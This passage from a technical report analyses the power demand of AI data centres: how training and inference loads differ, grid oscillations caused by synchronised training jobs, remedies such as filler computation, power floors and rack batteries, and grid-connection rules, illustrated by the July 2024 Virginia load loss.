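Vercellino and colleagues used these profiles to simulate the load of whole sites over a full year, in one-minute steps. One site, rated at 10 MW with about 2,840 servers, ran a mix of fine-tuning and training jobs, with arrival times based on records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The other, rated at 1 MW with 284 servers, answered coding and conversation requests that followed the pattern of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Both ratings exclude cooling and conversion losses. They simulated each site at four levels of use, defined as the average share of servers with work to do.

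| | 20% busy | 40% busy | 60% busy | 80% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site, average power (MW) | 2.38 | 3.56 | 4.74 | 5.91 |
| Training site, peak power (MW) | 6.08 | 7.34 | 7.31 | 7.32 |
| Training site, peak ÷ average | 2.56 | 2.06 | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| Inference site, average power (MW) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Inference site, peak power (MW) | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Inference site, peak ÷ average | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.52 | 1.21 |

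Based on the measured profiles, the training site peaked at about 73% of its power rating and the inference site at 80%, even with every server busy. At 2.8 kW each, the inference site's 284 servers draw 0.80 MW.

Measured minute by minute, the two simulated sites are about equally uneven. Vercellino and colleagues suggest that inference sites may disturb the grid less, because the ratio of peak to average was 9% lower for inference when averaged over the four levels. But nearly all of that gap comes from the 20% column, and at the other levels the two ratios differ by only 1–2%.

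The one-minute steps also average out the swings that most clearly distinguish training from inference. A load that alternates every second between 4 and 28 MW would appear in such a simulation as a steady 16 MW.

The 73% figure also comes from workloads unlike frontier pretraining. The largest measured job used 64 GPUs, and the simulated site ran between 2,500 and 10,000 jobs a day. These started at different times, so their power draws partly averaged out, much as those of inference requests do. A frontier pretraining run is one job on tens of thousands of chips, and it can fill a whole site, leaving nothing else large enough to offset its peaks. The measured fine-tuning job also worked its chips less hard than pretraining typically does. Each GPU processed one example at a time, the benchmark's default, because larger batches made the training unstable without further tuning. Developers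 of large models have strong reasons to do that tuning, and the chips in the production job from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA ran close to their TDP.

The researchers suggest that operators might install smaller electrical equipment where servers consistently draw less than their rated power. That seems reasonable for a site with many small jobs, once measurements confirm the lower draw. But the 73% figure is not a safe basis for sizing equipment at a site that may host pretraining.

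### Spare power in training and inference clusters

Earlier measurements in cloud data centres showed the opposite pattern to the simulation. According to Vercellino and colleagues, Patel and colleagues compared the peak draw of clusters with the power available to them in 2024. Training clusters had only about 3% to spare, because their chips peak at the same time, while inference clusters had about 21%. Individual inference servers also had high peaks, but at different times.

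An operator can use spare power to install more servers on the same supply. With 21% unused, a supply could support 1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27 times as many servers. Patel and colleagues' control system raised capacity by about 30%, slightly more than this 27%, because it could briefly slow some servers when too many peaked at once. With 3% unused, a supply could support only 1.03 times as many servers.

In the simulation, the training site had more spare capacity (27% of its rating) than the inference site (20%), the reverse of the 2024 result. The two results are compatible because the 2024 training clusters ran large synchronised jobs, while the simulated site ran small ones. A planner should ask how many chips the largest single job will use before applying either figure. The 2024 percentages also describe older hardware and predate the spread of AI agents, so they are more useful as evidence that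 synchronised jobs leave little spare capacity than as a guide to how much a new site will have.

### How the load changes over a day

Over a day, inference load instead has a more visible pattern than training load. In the simulated inference site, load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays than at the weekend. Averaging over many users smooths out the random variation in their behaviour, but not the daily and weekly schedules they share.

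A single pretraining run draws power day and night until it finishes or fails. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs and used 1.29 GWh, which is an average of 3.6 MW. Current clusters draw dozens of times as much, and their daily average is similarly flat apart from interruptions.

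Training sites that serve many researchers fall in between. Researchers submit jobs during their working day, but jobs wait in a queue when no servers are free. In the simulation, submissions rose after 8 a.m. and peaked after 4 p.m. With servers 80% busy on average, three-quarters of jobs waited, for an average of 6.5 hours. A job submitted at 5 p.m. with that wait would start at 11:30 p.m. Queued jobs from the day run at night, so the load flattens as the site gets busier.

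A live inference service can't keep all its servers busy around the clock, because its users expect an answer within seconds. When Vercellino and colleagues raised the inference site to 80% busy, about 15% of requests exceeded what the servers could handle within the time limit, compared with 3% at 60% busy. The operator therefore has to reserve some servers for the busiest hours, which leaves them underused at night.

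Average use seems to reflect this. *Power Grid Infrastructure for AI Data Centers* (Sajadi, Za'ter and colleagues, 2026) puts the utilisation of training servers at around 80% and that of inference servers at around 40%, with forecasts of 90% and 60% by 2028. In the simulation, a training site that is 80% busy averages 0.59 MW for each megawatt of rated computing, or 5.2 GWh a year, and an inference site that is 40% busy averages 0.39 MW, or 3.4 GWh a year. The training site therefore uses about 50% more energy, a difference that an estimate based on rated power alone would miss. The two works may not define utilisation in exactly the same way, so the calculation is approximate.

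These daily curves are based on limited data. The training pattern comes from one laboratory's records for six months of 2023. Load there was highest on Thursday and Saturday evenings, which is unlikely to be true of training in general. The Azure data set covers nine days of traffic. A utility planning for a particular site would do better to ask for hourly readings from a comparable site run by the same operator.

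Location may also come to affect the load curve. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) considers it most likely that operators will run urgent requests near users and heavier inference in regional hubs. The small sites near users would then have pronounced daily cycles, while the hubs would have longer ones.

### Energy over the life of a model

Over months, the important quantity is energy. A model's total is the energy of training plus the energy of every request it answers afterwards. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) defines a crossover point, the time at which inference has used as much energy as training did. With steady demand, that time is

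days to crossover = training energy ÷ (requests per day × energy per request)

A training run that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 100 × 24 × 90 = 216,000 MWh, or 216 GWh. If the finished model runs in a service that averages 50 MW, the service uses 1.2 GWh a day and matches the training total after 216 ÷ 1.2 = 180 days. After a year, it will have used 438 GWh, about twice as much as training. If the developer replaces the model after four months, inference will have used only 144 GWh, which is less than training used.

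A count of users or requests is a poor measure of a service's power demand because the energy per request varies widely between models. Chen and colleagues cite estimates for a long prompt that range from 0.45 watt-hours for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, to 39.2 for the reasoning model o3, though both models are now old. At the lower figure, 1.2 GWh a day would cover 2.7 billion requests, and at the higher one only 31 million.

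The amount of training work also does not by itself determine the energy used. When Vercellino and colleagues moved the same fine-tuning task from 2 servers to 16, it finished 2.9 times as fast but used roughly 2.8 times as much energy. With 16 servers, each update averaged over more examples, and the model needed more passes through the data to reach the target. The extra energy came from the benchmark's settings, and better tuning would probably have saved much of it. In the image job, energy tended to fall slightly as the researchers added servers.

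Experiments are usually the biggest omission from crossover estimates. Before a final run, developers train smaller models, test methods and abandon runs that go wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, found that OpenAI in 2024 and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai all spent most of their research and development computing budget on something other than final training runs. If experiments used twice as much energy as the 216 GWh run in the example, the total before release would be 648 GWh, and the 50 MW service would take 540 days to use as much.

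### How AI's electricity divides between training and inference

Published estimates of the current split between training and inference contradict one another. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in a 2026 report quoted by the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, says energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* cites an estimate that inference takes 80–90% of AI computing power. But *From Barrier to Bridge*, from May 2026, describes inference as a minority of AI computing energy, though a fast-growing one. Older figures that still circulate fall between these. Chen and colleagues give 60% inference and 40% training for Google, and a general split of 60% for inference, 30% for training and 10% for preparing and fine-tuning models.

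Figures for individual developers are more specific, but they mostly count money or computing capacity.

| Developer and period | Share for inference | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About a quarter to a third | Spending on computing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Computing capacity |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | Spending on computing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% for paying customers and 7% for free use | Spending on computing |

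The OpenAI row for 2024 is derived from spending figures collected by Epoch AI, and the row for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI uses reported costs of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. The newest row is based on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at least 66% went to training, research and internal use.

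Anthropic's share for paying customers fell from at most 44% a year earlier, even though its revenue rose fourteenfold. Rapid growth in customers therefore doesn't necessarily shift the balance towards inference. Anthropic also says that demand exceeded its available computing, so the split partly reflects how the company rationed it.

These developers aren't typical of AI computing worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the global total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and customers' work in the cloud. This could reconcile the IEA's view with the developers' accounts. If the five used 45% of AI computing and devoted 40% of it to inference, while everyone else devoted 85% to inference, inference's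 share worldwide would be 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.85, or about 65%. The 85% is an assumption, but the example shows that inference can use most AI computing worldwide even if frontier developers use most of theirs for research.

A share of spending also does not equal a share of energy. Epoch AI notes that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging. A rented server costs the same when idle, but an idle server at the National Laboratory of the Rockies drew only 15% of the power it used under heavy inference. R&D's share of electricity may therefore be lower than its share of cost.

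Inference probably uses more electricity than training worldwide, but a regulator shouldn't assume this is true of a particular developer or site. The useful figure is the operator's own energy use in kilowatt-hours, broken down into final training runs, experiments, inference for customers and internal inference.

### World and national totals

World totals usually come from the IEA. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh) for all data centres in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Data centres' consumption grew by 17% in 2025.

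Estimates from the consultancy Gartner start lower and grow faster. ETV Bharat's *Global Data Centre Energy Demand Jump 26% In 2026* (2026) gives them as 447 TWh in 2025, 565 TWh in 2026 and more than 1,200 TWh in 2030. The two organisations' estimates differ by less than a tenth for the recent past and by at least a fifth for 2030, so a policy that depends on the 2030 total should allow for both.

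All of these totals include ordinary data centres, but they are often mistaken for the electricity demand of AI alone. Gartner attributes 31% of the 2026 total, about 175 TWh, to AI servers. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) cites an IEA projection that AI-focused data centres will more than triple their use between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies less than 155 TWh in 2025. The Gartner figure covers servers and the IEA figure covers whole sites, so they should not match exactly, but they suggest that AI accounts for roughly a third of the total today and may reach half by 2030.

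Vercellino and colleagues report that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 76 TWh in 2018. Sajadi and colleagues cite a projection that this share will reach 6.7–12% by 2028. Most of the large AI sites now running were not yet operating in 2023, so that year's total is more useful as a baseline than as a current figure.

The 216 GWh training run in the earlier example equals about 0.04% of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2025. A single run therefore barely shows up in national statistics, although for three months it draws as much power from one point on the grid as a large industrial plant.

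### Work that is both training and inference

Training and inference are no longer cleanly separate, mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own answers. Generating those answers is inference, but the update that follows uses the same forward and backward passes and exchanges of data between chips as pretraining.

The load from reinforcement learning should have features of both training and inference. While the model generates answers, the chips work on separate problems, so their short power swings should mostly cancel out. Some answers take much longer than others, so power may fall gradually as chips run out of work, then jump when the update begins. Developers can overlap the two phases or run them on separate racks, which would make the jump smaller. Vercellino and colleagues did not measure reinforcement learning, and neither their fine-tuning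 profile nor their inference profile is a safe substitute for it.

Reinforcement learning also makes energy use harder to classify, because the model generates answers during training. If generating answers took 60% of the energy of a 216 GWh run, an operator who classifies energy by purpose would report all 216 GWh as training, while one who classifies it by type of computation would report 130 GWh as inference. Published training and inference shares may differ partly because of this choice, and partly because of how they count internal use of finished models, which Anthropic's figures group with research.

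Batch inference can make an inference site's load more like a training site's. A customer submits a large set of requests, for instance to summarise an archive, and accepts the answers hours later. The operator can queue this work and run it at night, much as a training site queues its jobs. Sajadi and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google have begun to offer delayed inference. With enough batch work, an inference site could draw nearly constant power around the clock.

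Batches can also start together. In the measurements on H100 servers, power rose very quickly once a batch began. If a scheduler started batches on 1,000 idle servers at the same moment, the load would jump by about 2.4 MW within seconds, with no averaging across servers. The scheduler can avoid this by staggering the starts, whereas training produces such jumps in every iteration.

Operators increasingly run training and inference on the same chips. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. At a site managed this way, the annual split between training and inference can hide days when one job uses most of the chips. To plan for the fastest swings in power demand, a grid planner needs to know the size of the largest synchronised job the operator may run, even if that job runs for only a few weeks a year.

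## How to limit the power swings of a training cluster

Generators have to match the load on a grid at every moment, but they change their output far more slowly than accelerators change their power draw. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that power fell at 193.7 MW per second when a fault stopped a job on a 40 MW cluster. A large gas turbine used for balancing may change its output by only 0.5 MW per second. Even a swing small enough for a grid to absorb can do harm if it repeats at the wrong frequency.

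### Why the frequency of a swing matters

Even weak pushes can make a swing go higher if they match its rhythm, an effect called resonance. Generators and the lines between them also have natural frequencies, called modes. After a single disturbance, they oscillate at these frequencies and then settle. A load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies adds energy in every cycle, so the oscillation grows until the system loses as much energy per cycle as the load adds. Choukse and colleagues distinguish three ranges of these frequencies.

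| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Generators in one region against those in another, over long transmission lines |
| 1–2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants |
| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine's shaft, which twist against one another |

Training iterations that last one to ten seconds make a cluster's power draw swing at 0.1–1 Hz. The main risk at these frequencies is that regions of the grid start to oscillate against each other. Alberta's grid has such oscillation modes at about 0.20–0.30 Hz and 0.35–0.45 Hz, according to a guide from its operator, AESO (2026).

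In 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz that reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). *EasyRider* states that the event damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues write that it caused no serious disruption. The event is good evidence that a local oscillation can travel the length of the East Coast, but these conflicting accounts make it weaker evidence that such an oscillation damages equipment.

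Shaft resonance is less likely but could do more damage, since repeated twisting can fatigue or break a shaft. Training swings are mostly too slow to cause it, but abrupt swings also contain faster components. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) also mentions additional fluctuations of 5–30 Hz while the chips are computing.

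### Calculating the swing

Chaudhary and colleagues treat a training job as a square wave, in which every chip switches between its TDP and idle. The swing at the grid connection is

ΔP = N × (TDP − idle power) ÷ η

where N is the number of chips and η is the share of grid power that reaches them. An H100 drops from 700 watts to about 100. With η at 0.9, that is 600 ÷ 0.9 = 667 watts per chip at the grid connection, and 100,000 chips swing by 66.7 MW.

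A square wave is the sum of many smooth waves. The main one repeats once per iteration, and the others, called harmonics, repeat two, three or more times as fast. If computing takes up a fraction d of each iteration, the main component has an amplitude of

ΔP₁ = (2 × ΔP ÷ π) × sin(π × d)

With d = 0.8, this gives 42.4 × 0.588 = 24.9 MW, so the main component rises and falls by about 25 MW around the average. In the worst case, d = 0.5, it would be 42.4 MW. The second harmonic in the example is still about 20 MW, so a job with 3.3-second iterations also strongly excites a mode at 0.6 Hz.

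Real jobs produce smaller components than these because chips don't fall all the way to idle or switch at exactly the same instant, so the formula gives a cautious first estimate.

The effect on the grid depends on damping, which determines how quickly an oscillation dies away. Chaudhary and colleagues applied their example to a standard model of the New England grid with 6.1 GW of load and a natural oscillation at 0.6 Hz. With light damping and iterations of 1.67 seconds, the 25 MW component grew into a 266 MW oscillation on the link to the neighbouring region. Within ten seconds, grid frequency had deviated from normal by more than the chosen limit of 0.05 Hz. The largest safe cluster was 66,900 chips with light damping (a damping ratio of 3%) and 222,900 with strong damping (10%).

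### Changing the length of an iteration

In the same model, lengthening each iteration from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds reduced the frequency deviation by a factor of 7.4. Developers can lengthen iterations without new hardware by changing how much data the chips process before each exchange, though this may slow training.

For 100,000 chips and light damping, Chaudhary and colleagues find only two dangerous ranges of iteration length, 1.61–1.72 and 3.27–3.40 seconds. Scheduling a job just outside them would be risky, because the dangerous ranges can move. In simulations of a different grid with a similar oscillation mode, Krajacic and colleagues found that the most dangerous frequency fell from 0.62 to 0.57 Hz as the swings grew, which corresponds to an increase in iteration length from 1.61 to 1.75 seconds. Real grids also have several modes, which change with the generators in use.

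The effect of power swings also depends on a data centre's location. On a weak simulated grid, a 150 MW data centre whose load swung 80 MW above and below its average made the voltage unstable, even though the oscillation mode was well damped. Two data centres in the same area caused roughly twice the voltage oscillation of one when they swung in step, but only about 3% of it when they swung half a cycle apart. Few operators could rely on that cancellation, because both training jobs would need to keep exactly the same rhythm for weeks.

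A new iteration length also leaves the swing as large as before, so it can't satisfy a limit on size or speed.

### What a utility specifies

Utilities can limit a load's swings in three ways:

- A ramp rate is the fastest permitted rise or fall, in megawatts per second or minute.
- A dynamic range is how far power may move over short intervals before the ramp limits apply.
- A frequency limit caps the size of oscillations within a band, such as 0.1–20 Hz.

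Ontario's grid operator, IESO, proposed strict limits in a 2026 draft of its *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System*. A site could ramp its power by no more than 20 MW per minute and 5 MW in any 15 seconds. Periodic oscillations below the grid frequency of 60 Hz could not exceed ±2.5 MW or ±0.25% of the site's nominal power, whichever is less, unless IESO has assessed the site's specific load profile.

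Meta plans for 1.39 kW of site power per H100. At that figure, the 100,000-chip site would have a nominal power of 139 MW and an oscillation limit of 0.35 MW. The main component of its power oscillation is 24.9 MW, about 70 times the limit. At the permitted ramp rate, a single 66.7 MW swing would take 200 seconds.

An oscillation limit can miss slow power swings because of how they are measured. For oscillations slower than 5 Hz, IESO would analyse ten-second stretches of data, which are too short to resolve a cycle longer than ten seconds. *EasyRider* reports that the largest dips in the production recording from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA come about every 22 seconds. A utility therefore needs the ramp limit as well.

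Alberta has not yet published numerical limits on oscillations. AESO keeps a 65 MW margin on its links to neighbouring grids for all short-term variations in supply and demand, and the swing in the example would use all of it.

### Filler computation

Software can keep a chip's power draw up by giving it useless arithmetic while it waits for data. Microsoft's Firefly monitors each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications when activity falls. It pauses them regularly to check whether the real work has resumed. Choukse and colleagues report that Firefly can hold power as high as the chip's thermal design power (TDP) and slows training by less than 5%.

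Firefly also occupies many of the servers' CPU cores. The filler work and the training job share a GPU context, so a fault in one can crash the other. If a cloud provider's customers control the GPUs directly, the provider needs their cooperation to run it. The software may also need retuning for each new job.

Meta's engineers considered two ways to start the filler only when a dip in power began. One required extensive changes to PyTorch, the software framework that the training code runs on, and the other relied on power readings that arrived too slowly. They instead chose a filler that runs all the time and can add nearly 800 watts per GB200. It avoids the chip's main memory and measures how long its own instructions take. A slowdown indicates that the training job needs the same circuits, so the filler stops using them.

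Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and reduced performance by less than 3%. On 83,000 GPUs, a 3% loss is like losing about 2,500 GPUs.

The extra energy used to fill the dips in power draw depends on how long and deep they are. An H100 that spends 80% of its time at 700 watts and 20% at 100 watts averages 580 watts. Filling the dips completely raises the average to 700 watts, which uses 21% more energy for the same training.

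### Power floors on the chip

NVIDIA's GB200 has a similar function built into its power controller. The operator sets a minimum power, how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip should stay at the minimum after work stops. The hardware reacts quickly, and a cloud provider can configure the function without the customer's help.

Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of TDP on the production recording and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. The increase in the square-wave example would be 18%, so the dips in the real job were probably shorter or shallower. The feature also wears out with use, and each chip keeps a lifetime count. Its expected life is reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but as of 2025 it had not been used in training long enough to confirm this.

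This control alone can't hold a 100 MW job within a 10 MW range. The highest available floor is 90% of TDP, and the lowest available cap on brief peaks is 110%. Power can therefore move by 20% of TDP, or 20 MW if the GPUs draw all 100 MW. If they draw 65% of the total, as in Meta's racks, the range is 13 MW.

Most racks' power supplies are designed to absorb the brief peaks. That would leave a swing of 10% of TDP, or 6.5 MW at Meta's share, but the job would depend on the power supplies as well as the chips. Another option is to add filler work, as Firefly does, which can raise power above the 90% floor.

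### Batteries and capacitors in the rack

Energy storage in the rack charges when the chips draw little power and discharges when they draw a lot. It loses energy only in charging and discharging, and can lower the peak draw. Choukse and colleagues argue that the rack is a good place for storage because the failure of one unit then barely affects the site's total power draw. Placing storage higher up in the power distribution system would bring no averaging benefit, since the power draws of all the racks rise and fall together.

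Capacitors suit the fastest changes in power. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage options, notes that supercapacitors tolerate extremely frequent charging with little wear. NVIDIA has put ordinary electrolytic capacitors in the power shelves of its GB300 racks. It also caps power at start-up and uses a "power burner" to let power fall gradually when work stops. NVIDIA claims these measures can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%, according to Utility Dive.

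However, the site may still fail to meet a frequency limit even with a lower peak. *EasyRider* estimates that these capacitors can only smooth swings lasting up to about 60 milliseconds, which is far shorter than a training iteration, so limiting slower swings still requires capping power or wasting energy. eeNews Europe reports that electrolytic capacitors can also fail at high temperatures.

*EasyRider*, a paper from Stanford, describes a 10 kW prototype that combines a passive filter for fast changes in power with a battery for slow ones. Circuits in the rack sense each change and respond directly, whereas batteries triggered by software can miss the start of a swing because rack readings may take up to a second to show it. In tests, the prototype limited changes in the power drawn from the grid to 10% of the rack's rated power per second.

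Jensen and colleagues, from the same group, derive how much energy such a battery must hold. Their formulas reduce to

energy = (power swing)² ÷ fastest permitted ramp

The prototype's setting lets power change by at most 6.67 MW per second, so smoothing the 66.7 MW swing requires 667 megajoules (185 kWh) of battery storage. Ontario's draft limit of 20 MW per minute would require 3.7 MWh. In both cases, the batteries need extra capacity, because cycling a battery through its full capacity wears it out quickly.

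The batteries must also be able to supply all 66.7 MW at once. Cells like the prototype's, which can discharge at 2.4 times their capacity per hour, would need about 28 MWh of capacity to do this. That would also be enough energy for the stricter ramp limit. Capacitors store much less energy, which helps explain why Choukse and colleagues consider it too expensive to size storage for the rare moments when a job starts or stops.

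The tested setting would still fail Ontario's draft oscillation limit. At 0.6 Hz it lets through about 2.7% of a swing, so the 24.9 MW component would shrink to 0.66 MW, which is above the 0.35 MW limit. If the same design were set to Ontario's ramp limit, it would reduce the component to about 0.03 MW.

Parts for the prototype cost $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that rate, parts for 100 MW of racks would cost $35 million. Mass production could lower that figure, but installation would add to it. The group's model predicts that the battery would last about 60 years with the power swings in one H100 recording, and about ten years with deeper, more frequent swings.

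The prototype used 19% less energy than filler software in a test on an old server with two GPUs. Much of that saving came from avoiding the filler's warm-up period, which would be a tiny part of a run that lasts weeks.

### Batteries for the whole site

A site battery smooths the total load at the grid connection and can handle slow changes that would drain small storage units in the racks. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes pairing a site battery with a supercapacitor to handle both long ramps and repeated swings.

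*EasyRider* lists three drawbacks of a battery at the grid connection. The swings still pass through the site's own power equipment, the operator must buy enough capacity for the expected peak up front, and one failure can expose the grid to the whole swing. The paper promotes a rack-level alternative, but the first drawback does apply to any battery at the grid connection. The other two are less serious if the operator installs the battery in several independent blocks. For larger clusters, Choukse and colleagues recommend site batteries as a supplement to rack-level measures.

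### Who bears the wasted energy

Filler and power floors waste electricity, and whoever pays the site's electricity bill pays for that waste. In a rented cluster, that may be the cloud provider or its customer, depending on the contract. For a job that averages 100 MW, an extra 10.5% is 92 GWh a year, which costs $9.2 million at 10 cents per kWh. Rack storage at $35 million would take nearly four years to pay for itself, not counting installation and battery losses. An operator that replaces its racks after five years may therefore see little financial reason to buy it.

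The extra 10.5 MW of filler also affects the public, because it takes up generating capacity and may add emissions. It makes the site look more efficient too, because filler counts as computing energy in its PUE. At a site with 100 MW of computing and a PUE of 1.10, adding 10.5 MW of filler lowers the PUE to 1.09 if the overhead stays the same. A regulator that requires smoothing should ask operators to report filler energy separately.

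Without smoothing, other grid users may pay for extra reserves and equipment. AESO considered solutions on the grid but found that they typically take longer to build and that dividing their cost would be highly complex. It therefore expects each data centre to deal with its own oscillations.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Different iteration length | Possibly slower training | The swing stays as large |
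| Filler computation | Extra energy and up to 3–5% of performance | Depends on software that can fail along with the job |
| Power floor on a GB200 | 10.5% more energy in one simulation | Power can still move by 20% of TDP |
| Rack storage with batteries | About $0.35 per watt for a prototype's parts | Tested only at 10 kW |
| Site battery | Large purchase at the outset | Leaves the site's own equipment exposed |

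The choice of method depends first on the utility's limits. If the only problem is that the swings match the frequency of one oscillation mode, changing the iteration length may be enough. Filler work or a power floor, which operators can use on hardware they already have, may be enough to meet a moderate limit on dynamic range. Limits as strict as those in Ontario's draft probably require energy storage.

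Choukse and colleagues recommend a combination that seems sensible for most large clusters. Rack storage handles the power swings within iterations, and the chips' own controls handle starts, stops and moments when the storage runs out. The storage system has to share its state of charge with the chips' controls so that they take over at the right time.

The same paper proposes a backstop that monitors the site's power for swings at dangerous frequencies, slows the chips if it detects any, and disconnects circuits if that fails. Disconnection should be a last resort, because the sudden loss of a large load also disturbs the grid.

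### Test results to ask for

Before a site runs its largest job, the operator should supply:

1. A recording of power at the grid connection during the largest job run so far, with more than 120 readings per second to cover oscillations up to 60 Hz.
2. An analysis of that recording by frequency, using the utility's own method, with the iteration length and the share of each iteration spent computing.
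3. Recordings of a start, a checkpoint and a sudden crash. The steepest ramp that Jensen and colleagues measured came from a fault.
4. Results with the filler stopped, the batteries empty or full, and some rack units switched off, from a part of the cluster small enough to be safe.
5. Energy use and training speed with smoothing on and off.

IESO's draft allows either factory-style or on-site tests. A utility should require on-site tests of smoothing, because testing one rack can't show how thousands behave together. The operator should repeat these tests after any change to the chips, the smoothing software or the size of the largest job, and recheck the frequencies of the power swings whenever the iteration length changes. Smoothing also hides the power pattern that a verifier might use to recognise training, so the unsmoothed recordings are worth keeping.

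The utility also has to tell the operator the frequencies of the grid's modes so that the operator can avoid them. If large turbines are nearby, someone needs to study their shafts as well. In an example from ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), a simulated load jumps between 25 and 100 MW near a 100 MW generator whose shaft has a natural frequency of 12 Hz. The engineers then compare the twisting force on the shaft with what the machine can withstand over its lifetime. This requires the shaft's design data, which the data-centre operator is unlikely to have.

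## How to set the terms for connecting AI data centres to the grid

A connection agreement for an AI data centre has to deal with both power swings and sudden disconnection, two risks that public debate often treats as one. Most of the swings come from training and happen while the site is working normally. Disconnection happens when a short disturbance elsewhere on the grid makes a site switch to its own batteries or generators. Any data centre can disconnect this way, because its power equipment responds to grid voltage regardless of what the chips are doing.

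| | Power swings | Sudden disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chips that compute and wait in step | A fault on the grid |
| Timing | Every few seconds, for as long as the job runs | One large drop, which can last for hours |
| Sites that can cause it | Mainly those with a large training job | All data centres |
| Remedy | Smoothing | Ride-through |

Smoothing a site's power swings does little to keep it from disconnecting, and vice versa. Batteries can make a training load perfectly flat, but the site will still disconnect during a grid fault if its protection settings are too sensitive. Demand at a site that stays connected through every fault can still swing by 60 MW every few seconds.

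Grid operators have long kept reserves for the sudden loss of a power station. When load disappears instead, generators briefly produce more than customers use, which raises the frequency, and less power flows through the lines, which raises the voltage.

### How Virginia lost 1,500 MW in July 2024

*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), gives the fullest account of the best-known disconnection. NERC writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic controls cut the line off and then tried to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. Each end of the line made three attempts, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting 42–66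 milliseconds. In the area that lost load, the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal.

The data centres' responses depended on their type of UPS. A battery UPS takes over at once and normally hands the load back to the grid when the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand. Some sites also count disturbances and move to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. They then stay on backup power until someone reconnects them.

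At the third voltage dip, 15.9 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load, 84% of the total, disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The utility's repeated attempts to reconnect the line had triggered the data centres' dip counters. A single attempt from both ends at once would have caused only two dips, one fewer than the usual limit. NERC therefore advises utilities to consider data centres when they set these controls, although fewer attempts would also leave some lines out of service after faults that would have cleared.

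The grid coped well. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal and came down when operators switched off equipment that supports it.

*Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), counts about 60 data-centre load points at 25–30 substations. Each load point lost between 2 and 85 MW, with an average of 25 MW. A campus can have several load points, so there may be fewer than 60 separate sites. NERC established that all the lost load was at data centres, but neither document identifies what the data centres were computing, so the event is not evidence of a danger specific to AI training. Cryptocurrency mines, which do no AI work, also drop load during ordinary faults, and NERC (2026) has published a separate review of that behaviour.

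### What a ride-through clause has to specify

Bauer's presentation also notes that data centres follow the ITIC curve, an industry guide to the voltage disturbances that computing equipment should tolerate. Under the curve, equipment should survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. In the Virginia dips, voltage fell below 70% of normal for more than 20 milliseconds, so servers built to the curve needed their UPSs to keep running. A utility can't reasonably demand that a site never use its batteries, but it can demand that the load return to the grid quickly and that several dips in a row not switch the whole site to diesel generators.

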